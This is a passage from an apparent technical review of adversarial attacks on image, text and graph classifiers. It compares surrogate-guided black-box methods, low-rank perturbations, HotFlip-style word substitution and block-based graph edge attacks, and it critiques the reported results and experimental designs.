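| Swin transformer | ResNet-50 | 53.4, 9.90 | 52.9, 9.25 | 39.4, 9.63 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | ResNet-50 | 25.3, 4.57 | 28.0, 4.85 | 22.7, 5.20 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | ConViT | 25.3, 4.57 | 24.6, 4.31 | 11.7, 3.75 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | Both | 25.3, 4.57 | 23.9, 3.97 | 11.3, 3.61 |

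With a surrogate of a similar design, Prior-OPT reduced the distortion by more than 60% at 2,000 queries and by about half at 10,000. It had the lowest distortion after 10,000 queries in most comparisons with 11 other attacks. Using more surrogates usually reduced the distortion further. On the Swin transformer, Prior-OPT's final distortion fell from 9.63 with ResNet-50 alone to 2.58 with five surrogates, four of them transformers or related designs.

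The choice of starting point matters more when queries are scarce. SQBA, another label-only attack with one surrogate, had a mean distortion of 8.9 on ResNet-101 after 1,000 queries, about half of Prior-OPT's 18.4. When both attacks started from a perturbation that PGD had found on the surrogate, Prior-OPT had the lower distortion, 4.9 against 6.9. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, SQBA and Prior-Sign-OPT did best. Prior-OPT helps less there because random directions work better in a smaller space.

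The surrogates helped even when their training differed from the target's. CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions instead of ImageNet labels. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT's mean distortion on a CLIP model was 35.7, whereas Prior-OPT's was 18.2 with ResNet-50 as its surrogate and 5.7 with five ImageNet networks. Ma and colleagues used only images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, which may have favoured the surrogates somewhat.

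Prior-OPT with two adversarially trained surrogates did best on both datasets against networks defended by adversarial training and by TRADES, a related training method. But on ImageNet, the surrogates and the defended targets were all ResNet-50 networks. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was defended may not have such a closely matched surrogate.

Saving queries with a surrogate also increases computing time. On ResNet-101, 10,000 queries took 112 seconds per image with Sign-OPT and 342 seconds with Prior-OPT, which used one surrogate.

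### What a poor surrogate costs

*Subspace Attack* varied the quality of its surrogates by training them on different numbers of images. The target in this table is the CIFAR-10 WRN, and the largest training set is the one used to train the target.

| Surrogates' training images | Highest dropout | Mean queries | Median queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | None | 59 | 12 | 1.4% |
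| 50,000 | 50% | 111 | 14 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | None | 239 | 16 | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 212 | 22 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | None | 519 | 48 | 9.6% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 392 | 60 | 0.3% |
| No surrogates (Bandits-TD) | – | 713 | 266 | 1.2% |

Without dropout, the attack was faster than Bandits-TD on the images where it succeeded, but it failed more often at every level of surrogate quality, and eight times as often with the weakest surrogates. Dropout nearly eliminated these failures by giving the attack more directions to try. But it raised the mean number of queries when the surrogates were very good, because the extra directions were then mostly unhelpful.

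Dropout also made a large collection of surrogates unnecessary. With dropout, the attack failed on 0.6% of images using a single VGG-19 surrogate trained on 2,000 images, and on 0.3% using all five surrogates, a difference of three images. Computing all five gradients at every step did not appreciably change the failure rate or the number of queries.

With a poor surrogate, Prior-OPT wastes the queries it spends measuring the slope along the surrogate's gradient. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, is apparently a poor guide to the vision transformer. With that surrogate, Prior-OPT had less distortion than Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries but 14% more after 10,000. When Ma and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distortion instead, Prior-OPT ended at 0.123 and Sign-OPT at 0.064.

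Surrogates are harder to use in targeted attacks because a ray that reaches the target class in one model may not reach it in another. When it doesn't, Ma and colleagues aim the surrogate's gradient at another wrong class along the ray. On the vision transformer, Prior-OPT with two surrogates had a mean distortion of 12.7 after 20,000 targeted queries. Sign-OPT reached that level between 10,000 and 15,000 queries. After 20,000, its mean distortion was 8.3, compared with 7.5 for Prior-Sign-OPT, which uses only one query for each surrogate direction. In general, Prior-OPT did better in targeted attacks below about 5,000 queries, and Prior-Sign-OPT did better above that.

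The clearest test of a narrow search removed all the random directions. Ma and colleagues ran targeted attacks on GC ViT, another transformer, with and without random directions, using Prior-Sign-OPT's equal weights in both cases. An attack succeeded if its ℓ2 distortion was below 12.27.

| Directions | Mean ℓ2 after 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 | Success after 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
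| Random only (Sign-OPT) | 53.0 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 61.2% |
| One surrogate only | 52.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 2.7% |
| Two surrogates only | 41.5 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 11.6% |
| One surrogate and random | 52.5 | 26.9 | 12.6 | 62.9% |
| Two surrogates and random | 51.5 | 25.1 | 11.4 | 66.0% |

After 1,000 queries, the attack restricted to two surrogate gradients had the lowest distortion of the five, but by 5,000 it had stopped improving. Once no step along the surrogate gradients shortens the ray, the attack stays at the same point and computes the same gradients again. Random directions prevent this because each new set offers another chance of progress. They also give the estimate a minimum quality that doesn't depend on the surrogates.

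*Subspace Attack*, by contrast, reported that random directions helped little, and it used dropout to escape the same trap. The difference probably comes from the query budgets. A random direction typically has a cosine of only 1/√d to the gradient, so a few of them barely help an attack that usually succeeds within a hundred queries. Gradients from a surrogate with dropout are better aligned because the remaining part of the network can still recognise images to some extent. Ma and colleagues allow 10,000 to 20,000 queries and keep reducing the distortion throughout, so the small gains from random directions can add up.

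## Restricting perturbations to low rank

Some recent attacks narrow the search to perturbations of "low rank". This can mean that each colour channel of the perturbation, treated as a matrix of pixels, has low rank. It can also mean that the perturbation lies in the span of a few gradient vectors. Neither property implies the other. White-box perturbations restricted in the first sense take less memory to store but usually succeed slightly less often. One black-box attack justified by the second sense reportedly needs far fewer queries, probably because it uses smooth search directions and knowledge of a surrogate model.

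### Rank and singular values of an image channel

One colour channel of a 224-by-224 perturbation is a matrix D with 224 rows and 224 columns. The singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple patterns:

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern uvᵀ multiplies one profile running down the image by another running across it. The weights σ are the singular values, in decreasing order, and the rank of D is the number of nonzero singular values. Their squares add up to the squared ℓ2 norm of D, and their sum is the nuclear norm, another measure of size.

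An N-by-N channel of rank r can be stored as the product of an N-by-r matrix and an r-by-N matrix, which hold 2rN numbers in total. This saves memory when r is below N/2. The matrices of rank r or less don't form a subspace. For example, the sum of two rank-1 matrices can have rank 2.

Smooth perturbations have low rank. Each wave pattern of the discrete cosine transform has rank 1, and a perturbation built from the lowest 28 × 28 frequencies has rank at most 28. But low-rank perturbations need not be smooth. A fine checkerboard of +1s and −1s has rank 1, and so does a perturbation that changes a single pixel.

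In a linear model, the best perturbation of rank r keeps the r leading patterns of each channel of the gradient. The smallest ℓ2 distortion then rises by a factor of 1/alignment, as it does when perturbations are restricted to a subspace. The table shows this increase when the gradient is pure noise, with independent, normally distributed entries in a large square matrix.

| Singular values kept | Share of squared length | Least ℓ2 distortion, relative to full rank |
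|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 31% | 1.8 times |
| Top 20% | 54% | 1.4 times |
| Top 50% | 89% | 1.06 times |

Even in noise, the largest fifth of the singular values account for more than half of the squared length, so a perturbation counts as approximately low-rank only if it is more concentrated than that.

### PGD with a factored perturbation

Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024), in *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, write each channel of the perturbation as a product UV, where U has r columns and V has r rows. Their attack, LoRa-PGD, repeats three steps:

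1. Multiply U by V, scale the result to the permitted ℓ2 length, add it to the image and clip the pixels to the valid range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to U and V.
3. Scale each gradient to unit length and add it to its factor.

The attacks ran for ten steps on 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with ℓ2 limits of 0.5 and 0.25. The table gives the percentage of images whose predicted class did not change, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The low-rank runs shown here started from a fast gradient sign step on the target model. Ranks are percentages of the maximum.

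| Model | Rank 10% | Rank 30% | Rank 50% | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (Wang) | 88.3 | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10, robust (Rice) | 74.7 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet, standard | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, robust (Wong) | 34.7 | 33.0 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
| ImageNet, robust (Salman) | 44.0 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 39.9 |

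Ordinary PGD was stronger than LoRa-PGD on all eight adversarially trained networks, at every rank and from every starting point tested. LoRa-PGD did slightly better on the standard CIFAR-10 network, by 40 images out of 5,000 at rank 50%, so ten steps of PGD must have missed some perturbations within the limit.

Savostianova and colleagues also ran ordinary PGD and kept only the r leading patterns of the result, which worked about as well as LoRa-PGD. This matches the linear model's prediction and suggests that searching within the low-rank set finds little that a full-space search would miss.

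Low-rank attacks look much better when they have the same nuclear norm as PGD. At rank 10%, the share of unchanged predictions fell to 71.8% on Wang's network and 14.6% on Wong's, compared with 85.0% and 30.4% for PGD. Savostianova and colleagues attribute this to the attack concentrating on sensitive parts of the spectrum, but a simpler explanation is that a low-rank perturbation can have a greater ℓ2 length for the same nuclear norm. A 32-by-32 channel with 32 singular values of 1 has a nuclear norm of 32 and an ℓ2 length of 5.7. If only three equal singular values make up that nuclear norm, the length is 18.5. PGD's singular values are not equal, so the real difference is smaller. Still, the lowest rank did best under the nuclear-norm limit and worst under the ℓ2 limit, as expected if the extra length explains the result.

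The low-rank factors save memory only in storage. On CIFAR-10, they took 19% as much memory as full perturbations at rank 10%, 63% at rank 30% and the same amount at rank 50%. This saving could help someone who computes perturbations in advance for adversarial training. During the attack, the network still processes full-size images, and LoRa-PGD was slightly slower than PGD, taking 728 milliseconds per batch of 100 ImageNet images compared with 717. Reducing PGD's result to low rank with a singular value decomposition took 3,167 milliseconds.

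Restricting perturbations to low rank has a clearer purpose against a defence that assumes ordinary perturbations are not low-rank. One such defence deletes random pixels and fills them in on the assumption that the image has low rank. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020), in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, designed an attack partly to test this defence. The attack limits the nuclear norm of the perturbation, and each step mixes in one rank-1 pattern taken from the gradient. The resulting perturbation should survive the reconstruction better, much as a low-frequency perturbation survives JPEG compression. They report success rates comparable to standard attacks with perturbations too small to see. Larger perturbations look like blur, so low-rank perturbations built from gradients tend to be smooth as well.

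### What the row-space argument proves

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) offers a proof that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank. The proof uses the Jacobian J, in which each row is the gradient of one class's score. In the linear model, the smallest perturbation that changes the class is a multiple of the difference between the rival class's row and the correct class's row. It therefore lies in the row space of J, whose dimension is at most the number of classes. The gradient at each step of PGD is also a weighted sum of rows of J. For ImageNet, the row space has at most 1,000 of the input's 150,528 dimensions.

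The algebra is correct, but it holds for any differentiable model with 1,000 outputs, whatever it has learned. It also does not limit the rank of the perturbation as an image. For example, in a linear model with two classes, w could be arranged as a 224-by-224 matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The smallest perturbation would then lie on a single line in the input space, but its matrix would have rank 224, the maximum. A bound of 1,000 could not restrict the rank of a 224-by-224 matrix anyway. The paper cites this argument when it proposes storing PGD's perturbations as pairs of thin matrices, but only the experiments with LoRa-PGD give that proposal some support.

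The row space also changes as the input moves. After several steps, the perturbation combines gradients from different row spaces. If the attack uses the signs of the gradient, as PGD does under ℓ∞, even the first step generally leaves the row space. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) found that larger perturbations were less aligned with the leading singular vector of the Jacobian at the original image, for every training method it tested.

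A white-box attacker can allow for this by recomputing the Jacobian. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) repeatedly optimise combinations of the Jacobian's singular vectors to put up to 30 chosen classes at the top of the model's ranking, in a chosen order. They report beating the previous best attack on four ImageNet networks. A black-box attacker needs directions that work for many images, like the gradient eigenvectors that Dohmatob and colleagues analyse, but the row-space argument does not show that such directions exist.

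### What the singular values show

The paper first compares the singular values of images before and after an attack. Across PGD and CW attacks on several networks, about 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet and about 80% on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. From this, it concludes that perturbations have low rank.

This measures how the image's singular values change, not the rank of the perturbation. For example, a two-by-two image with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere has singular values 2 and 1. Adding 0.1 to every entry is a rank-1 perturbation, but it changes both singular values, to 2.11 and 1.09. Rotating the image's columns by a small angle is a rank-2 perturbation, but it changes neither. The measurements show that attacks leave most of an image's singular values almost unchanged in relative terms. Random noise of the same length might do the same,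 but the paper does not report that comparison.

In a second, more informative test, the paper kept only the top 20% of the singular values of CW perturbations for 1,000 images. The median ℓ2 length rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Removing singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so the paper must have enlarged the reduced versions, presumably until they worked again. In a linear model, a 7% increase implies that the top 20% held about 87% of the squared length. Pure noise would hold 54% and need a median length of about 3.1. This is fair evidence that CW perturbations are closer to low rank than noise is, although 87% is an overestimate if the original attack went further past the boundary than necessary.

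Savostianova and colleagues found that PGD's perturbations had a smaller nuclear norm on adversarially trained networks than on standard ones. If the perturbations all reached the same ℓ2 limit, those on the adversarially trained networks were concentrated in fewer singular values. This fits with *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020), which found that robust networks rely on the low-rank part of an image and make little use of its higher-rank detail. How close a perturbation comes to low rank therefore seems to depend on how the network was trained. A bound based only on the number of classes cannot explain this dependence.

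### An autoencoder that supplies search directions

The paper's black-box attack does not restrict matrix rank at all. It trains an autoencoder on surrogate gradients and uses the decoder to generate search directions:

1. Compute a surrogate's gradients on auxiliary images. The main tests used a DenseNet-121 and 9,000 images.
2. Multiply each gradient by an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the surrogate's decision.
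3. Train the autoencoder to compress and reconstruct both the original and the masked gradients.
4. During the attack, draw random vectors in the compressed space, decode them, and use the results wherever an existing attack would use random noise.

The paper added these directions to three attacks that use only the label the target model outputs: HopSkipJump (HSJA), Sign-OPT and RamBoAttack, which is designed to escape poor local solutions. HSJA tests random directions at the decision boundary and averages them, weighting each by +1 or −1 according to the label it produces. It then steps along the average and returns to the boundary by binary search.

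Each cell gives the median ℓ2 distortion without and with the autoencoder, followed by the success rates. An attack counted as successful if its distortion was at most 2, or at most 10 for targeted attacks. These results use attribution maps from GradCAM, and three other methods gave similar results.

| Attack | Vision transformer, ImageNet | EfficientNet, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CUB-200 | ResNet-34, Stanford Cars |
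|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 1.63 → 1.07; 61% → 80% | 2.05 → 1.40; 49% → 69% | 2.64 → 0.82; 34% → 80% | 2.94 → 2.51; 27% → 41% |
| Sign-OPT | 5.57 → 1.71; 25% → 54% | 5.32 → 2.46; 14% → 43% | 3.05 → 0.55; 33% → 93% | 3.09 → 2.23; 33% → 40% |
| RamBoAttack | 1.88 → 1.10; 54% → 81% | 2.05 → 1.32; 46% → 74% | 2.53 → 1.04; 40% → 72% | 2.73 → 1.79; 34% → 58% |
| HSJA, targeted | 4.14 → 2.78; 94% → 99% | 6.50 → 5.84; 72% → 76% | 9.14 → 3.64; 57% → 99% | 9.62 → 6.63; 56% → 92% |

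Distortion fell in every case, with the largest drop on the bird classifier. The largest gains partly reflect weak baselines. On both ImageNet networks, Sign-OPT produced more distortion even with the autoencoder than HSJA did without it. Most tests used only 100 images, so the smallest differences in success rate could be due to chance. In the score-based bandit attack, the median fell from 10.55 to 4.00 on ImageNet and from 11.18 to 2.73 on CUB-200.

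Ordinary HSJA needed about 10,000 queries to bring the bird classifier's accuracy down to 66%, while the autoencoder version needed fewer than 1,000. But ordinary HSJA reached 66% only at the end of its run, when its progress had probably slowed, so the tenfold saving comes from comparing a late stage of one attack with an early stage of the other.

The paper also reports results for HSJA against four defended networks. Success is measured at an ℓ2 limit of 2 for the first two networks and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 for the other two.

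| Defence | Median distortion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CUB-200 | 2.95 → 0.88 (ℓ2) | 26% → 76% |
| Defensive distillation, CUB-200 | 2.65 → 1.16 (ℓ2) | 43% → 72% |
| Adversarial training (Salman), ImageNet | 0.02 → 0.01 (ℓ∞) | 42% → 53% |
| Adversarial training (Chen), ImageNet | 0.04 → 0.03 (ℓ∞) | 24% → 41% |

The TRADES result is weak evidence about robust models, because the defence had barely worked. Ordinary HSJA needed a median distortion of 2.95 on that network, compared with 2.64 on the undefended one. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities, was already known to be weak. On the two public adversarially trained models, the success rate rose by 11 and 17 percentage points.

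The surrogate did not have to match the target closely. In attacks on a bird classifier trained from scratch, ordinary HSJA had a median distortion of 1.81. With the autoencoder, the median was 0.58 using gradients from ImageNet photographs, 0.79 using photographs of cars and 0.75 using faces. Cutting the number of ImageNet photographs from 9,000 to 1,000 raised the ImageNet median only to 0.72. On the vision transformer, three different surrogates gave medians of 1.24 to 1.43, compared with 1.63 for ordinary HSJA.

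### Low rank, smoothness or surrogate knowledge

Low matrix rank can't explain these savings by itself. If an attacker draws the entries of both factors of a rank-r matrix from a normal distribution, the squared cosine between the resulting matrix and any fixed gradient averages 1/d, the same as for ordinary noise. To save queries, the directions must have something else in common with the target's gradient.

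Smoothness is one possible explanation. The decoder enlarges a coarse grid sixteenfold in each direction, so its outputs probably vary gradually across the image. It would also learn smoothness from the gradients of face photographs, which could be why they worked almost as well as gradients from ImageNet.

The nearest existing test is in *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), which ran HSJA with directions from three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth as many as the full space. Two were smooth and needed no surrogate. The third was spanned by the principal components of gradients from five surrogates. The table gives success rates for targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 over 50 pairs of ImageNet images, where success required a mean squared error of at most 0.001.

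| Directions | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full space | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Enlarged from a 56-by-56 grid | 40% | 74% | 98% |
| Low frequencies | 42% | 76% | 96% |
| Principal components of surrogate gradients | 36% | 74% | 98% |

Smoothness alone matched the surrogates here. An autoencoder might still extract more from surrogate gradients than principal components do, as it did in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*. But that paper's principal-component version kept 9,024 components from only 9,000 images. If each image supplied one gradient vector, there were at most 9,000 components to find, so the method discarded nothing. By comparison, Li and colleagues used 280,000 images.

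The 2026 paper was also not the first to use an autoencoder. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes NonLinear-BA, which used autoencoders and other generative models to estimate gradients at the boundary. The 2026 paper does not compare its attack with NonLinear-BA or QEBA, and it has no smooth baseline without a surrogate.

A direct test would run HSJA with the same images and number of queries, changing only the decoded directions. Shuffling the rows and columns of each direction keeps its rank and singular values but destroys its smoothness. If the shuffled directions did no better than noise, rank would not be the cause of the gain. Giving random signs to each direction's frequency coefficients keeps the strength of every frequency but removes the shapes learned from the surrogate. If these directions worked as well as the originals, smoothness would explain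 the gain, and any shortfall would measure what the surrogate adds. Another test could train the same autoencoder on photographs instead of gradients, as *AutoZOOM* (2018) did for an earlier black-box attack.

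## Choosing which words or graph edges to change

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a word cannot change slightly, and in most graphs two nodes either share an edge or do not. The attacker therefore has to pick from a finite list of changes, which is usually far too long to test in full. For example, a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allow about 600,000 single replacements and about 170 billion pairs of replacements.

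Gradients can cut a long list of possible word or edge changes down to a few candidates, which the attacker then tests by running the model. This saves much computation, but the gradient is a rough guide. In a 2020 benchmark of text attacks, ranking words by their gradients usually did only slightly better than taking them in random order. For large graphs, computing the gradient for every possible edge takes too much memory, so attackers work on a small, changing selection of edges.

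### Scoring every replacement with one gradient

A neural text classifier first looks up each word in a table of embeddings, which are vectors that the model learned during training. Every later step is differentiable, so the attacker can compute gᵢ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. Replacing word a at that position with word b moves the embedding by e_b − e_a. If the loss were linear, it would change by

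s(i, b) = (e_b − e_a) · gᵢ

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses a slightly different form of this score. It represents each word or character as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own entry and 0s elsewhere. Replacing a with b lowers entry a by 1 and raises entry b by 1, so the score is the derivative for b minus the derivative for a. The derivative for any word w is e_w · gᵢ, so the two forms are equal.

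One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradients at all 20 positions. Multiplying these gradients by the embedding table then gives all 600,000 scores, whereas measuring the true losses would take 600,000 forward passes.

To change several words or characters, HotFlip uses beam search. It keeps the b most promising altered texts, computes a gradient for each, extends each by one more change and again keeps the best b. It scores a sequence of changes by adding up their estimated effects on the loss, each computed from the gradient at the text just before that change. It doesn't measure the candidates' true loss before choosing among them.

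Other attacks add that check. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), which attacks text retrieval rather than classification, shortlists the highest-scoring words at each position. It runs the model on candidates from these shortlists and keeps the one with the best true loss. If none improves the loss, it moves to the next tier of candidates. With 100 candidates, each step requires one gradient computation and 100 further runs of the model. Some methods still skip the check. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a version that makes the highest-scoring replacement directly and then repeats.

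### Why the estimate can fail

Replacing a word can move its embedding a long way, and, as with pixels, the gradient can change over that distance. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most λ, the score for a replacement at distance D can be wrong by up to λD²/2. For a given direction, the score is proportional to D but the possible error is proportional to D², so the highest scores tend to go to distant words, whose scores are the least reliable.

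For example, suppose four candidate words lie in the direction of the gradient from the current word, each at a different distance, and that moving a distance u in that direction changes the loss by 4u − 1.5u².

| Distance to the new word | Estimated rise in loss | True rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 12 | −1.5 |

The word with the highest gradient score makes the attack worse. Testing the top two words finds a rise of 2, and testing the top three finds the best word. Testing can correct the order within a shortlist, but it can't recover a good word that isn't on it.

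Rules that preserve the meaning of a text also shorten the jumps between old and new word embeddings. Ebrahimi and colleagues require the two embeddings to have a cosine similarity above 0.8. If both have the same length, the distance between them is then less than about 0.63 times that length, compared with 1.41 times for perpendicular embeddings.

*SemAttack* (2022) adjusts the embeddings continuously using a version of the CW loss and maps the result back to real words after each round. It does this instead of scoring replacements by the gradient, on the grounds that text is discrete. Continuous adjustment lets the attack follow a curved loss, but mapping back to a word is itself a jump, and the benefit can disappear if no permitted word is close to the adjusted embedding.

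*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested a related estimate inside a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It shrank the model's internal state for one token (a word or part of a word) at one layer and recorded how much the log-probability of the answer fell. The test used eight worked solutions to school mathematics problems. In the quarter of cases where shrinking the state to zero had the largest effect, the median drop was within about 10% of the first-order prediction.

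This is encouraging, but shrinking a state only moves it along one line towards zero, which is different from swapping a word. A median can also hide large errors for individual tokens. An attack depends on the top-ranked candidates, and for pixels those had less than a fifth of their predicted effect.

### HotFlip on characters and words

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. The attack could alter up to 10% of an article's characters and used a beam search that kept ten candidate texts at each step. On average, it altered 4.18% of the characters to make the classifier choose a wrong topic with a confidence of at least 0.5. Even when they required a confidence of 0.9, it succeeded on more than 90% of articles. A greedy search did worse, especially when the required confidence was high.

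They then trained the classifier on different kinds of altered text and attacked it again, using only character replacements.

| Training | Success rate of HotFlip |
|---|---|
| Ordinary articles | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 95.63% |
| Continuous noise added to the embeddings | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's own character changes | 69.32% |

In this test, training on HotFlip's character changes gave the most protection, even though the version used for training made all its changes using a single gradient. It worked better than training on continuous noise, which could move embeddings in any direction but mostly produced ones that don't correspond to any character.

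The attack found far fewer examples when it replaced whole words in film reviews. Besides meeting the similarity limit, the new word had to be the same part of speech and couldn't be another form of the original, and common function words couldn't be changed. Under these rules, one or two replacements fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not report an exhaustive search, so it isn't clear how many failures came from the rules and how many from using the gradient to choose replacements.

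*OutFlip* (2021) uses the same word score, with similar limits on meaning and part of speech, to generate text outside a classifier's known categories. When such limits leave only a few replacements for each word, the attacker can test them all, and the harder choice is which positions to try first.

### Ranking words by gradient, by deletion or at random

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared ways of choosing which words to change while keeping the permitted replacements fixed. They attacked a transformer (BERT) and an older recurrent network (an LSTM). Most of their attacks ranked the words once, then went down the list, testing every permitted replacement for each word and keeping the best one.

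They ranked words by the length of the gradient, ‖gᵢ‖, or by how much the model's output changed when the word was either deleted or replaced with a placeholder for unknown words. As a control, they took the words in random order. A full greedy search used no ranking and tested replacements for every remaining word at each step.

The table gives results on BERT for two of the three sources of replacements. Yelp and MR are collections of reviews, and the task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries per successful attack, with no limit on queries.

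| Dataset | Source of replacements | Full greedy search | Deletion ranking | Gradient ranking | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Embedding neighbours | 39.5%; 810 | 33.7%; 189 | 33.2%; 55 | 29.9%; 61 |
| Yelp | HowNet, a database of meanings | 93.2%; 3,668 | 91.9%; 364 | 77.6%; 189 | 72.3%; 279 |
| MR | Embedding neighbours | 20.6%; 35 | 17.0%; 29 | 19.8%; 14 | 17.6%; 12 |
| MR | HowNet | 78.6%; 214 | 53.6%; 59 | 56.6%; 46 | 48.8%; 49 |
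| SNLI | Embedding neighbours | 19.8%; 7 | 18.5%; 22 | 18.8%; 5 | 18.3%; 5 |
| SNLI | HowNet | 87.3%; 77 | 84.8%; 47 | 68.4%; 25 | 82.6%; 30 |

The gradient ranking had a higher success rate than random order in 12 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and replacements, but the median gain across all 15 was only one percentage point. On SNLI with HowNet, it did 14 points worse than random order, a gap too large to be chance with 1,000 test examples. The order can affect the final result because each replacement stays in place and changes the effect of later ones.

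Deletion did better than the gradient in eight combinations and worse in six. It needs one query per word before it can start, so the gradient ranking used fewer queries in every combination. Random order also avoids those queries, so most of the saving doesn't come from information in the gradient.

The benchmark's gradient ranking uses only the length ‖gᵢ‖, which makes it cruder than HotFlip's method. This length gives the steepest slope at position i in any direction, but the permitted synonyms may all lie in other directions. Ranking each word by its best s(i, b) would account for this, but Yoo and colleagues did not test it. They found that multiplying the placeholder score by the largest gain from an actual replacement raised the success rate in all 15 combinations. This method needed many more queries, but the result supports the idea that a good ranking depends on the available replacements.

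Narrowing the search to one ranked list made it faster but usually lowered the eventual success rate. On Yelp and MR, the ranked searches succeeded more often at small query budgets, but the full greedy search overtook them at larger ones. The ranked searches also changed more words. On Yelp reviews that every method could attack, with embedding neighbours as replacements, successful attacks on BERT changed 3.4% of the words under the full search and 6.9% under the deletion ranking.

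### Searching a graph one block at a time

A graph neural network classifies each node of a graph, such as a paper in a citation network, from its own features and those of the nodes linked to it. The attacker adds or removes up to Δ edges. A graph with n nodes has n² ordered pairs, and each pair is a possible change. A citation graph with 169,343 papers therefore has 28.7 billion possible changes.

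PGD can search these pairs by giving each one a probability p of changing. Its memory use grows with n², and Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, estimate that it would need about 1 terabyte for this graph. Their alternative, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), keeps only b pairs in memory at a time:

1. Draw a block of b random pairs and set every p to 0.
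2. Run the network with edges that are partly present, adding p to the weight of a missing edge or subtracting it from that of an existing one. Compute the gradient for the block and raise the loss by one gradient step.
3. Clip every p to between 0 and 1. If they add up to more than Δ, lower them all by the same amount before clipping, so that they add up to Δ.
4. Keep the pairs with positive p and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half are positive, drop those with the lowest p until half the block is free.
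5. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and continue the gradient steps on the final block.

The result is still a set of probabilities, which the attack must turn into real edges. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes trying the Δ most probable changes and several random samples, then keeping whichever works best. As with the long jump between words, this step can introduce error, because an edge that is 30% present may have a different effect from a whole one. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring this error.

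A greedy version, GR-BCD, changes the pairs with the largest gradients in each block. The table gives the accuracy of a standard graph network on Cora ML, a small citation graph, after changes equal to 10% of the graph's edges. Accuracy before the attack was 82.7%. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Pairs in memory | Probabilities (PGD or PR-BCD) | Greedy changes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.2% | 64.1% |
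| Random blocks | 64.5% | 62.2% |

The block attacks did slightly better, but this doesn't show that leaving out edges helps. Cora ML has only 7.9 million ordered pairs. PR-BCD used blocks of 1 million and replaced at least half of the block in each of about 400 rounds, so nearly every pair must have entered the block many times. The two probability attacks also used different learning rates.

The choice of loss mattered much more. With ordinary cross-entropy, the greedy search over all pairs wasted much of Δ on nodes that the network already misclassified, and it reduced accuracy only to 73.6%. When the loss counted only correctly classified nodes, the search reduced accuracy to the 64.1% in the table.

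### How large the block should be

Memory use grows roughly in proportion to the block size. These are the figures for attacks on all nodes at once.

| Graph | Ordered pairs | Block size | Share of pairs in the block | Peak memory | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 7.9 million | 1 million | 13% | 0.34 GB | 0.12 s |
| PubMed | 389 million | 2.5 million | 0.64% | 0.89 GB | 0.32 s |
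| Large citation graph | 28.7 billion | 10 million | 0.035% | 4.29 GB | 1.55 s |

On small graphs, Geisler and colleagues found that a wide range of block sizes worked about as well as keeping every pair in memory, and sometimes better. On larger graphs, block size had more effect on success, although running more rounds could strengthen the attack. A block must be larger than Δ, or it can't hold all the changes the attacker may make. GR-BCD doesn't have this limit because it spreads its changes over many blocks.

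An attack can be strong even if it never considers most of the possible edges. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly what a network that ignores the edges achieves. With blocks of 10 million and 400 rounds of replacement, PR-BCD would consider at most about 0.13% of the possible edges. Nobody can run the full search on this graph for comparison, so there may be much better changes among the edges it would miss.

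Random blocks also limit the attack almost entirely to adding edges, because existing edges are rare in the product graph. A block of 10 million node pairs would contain only about 200 of them.

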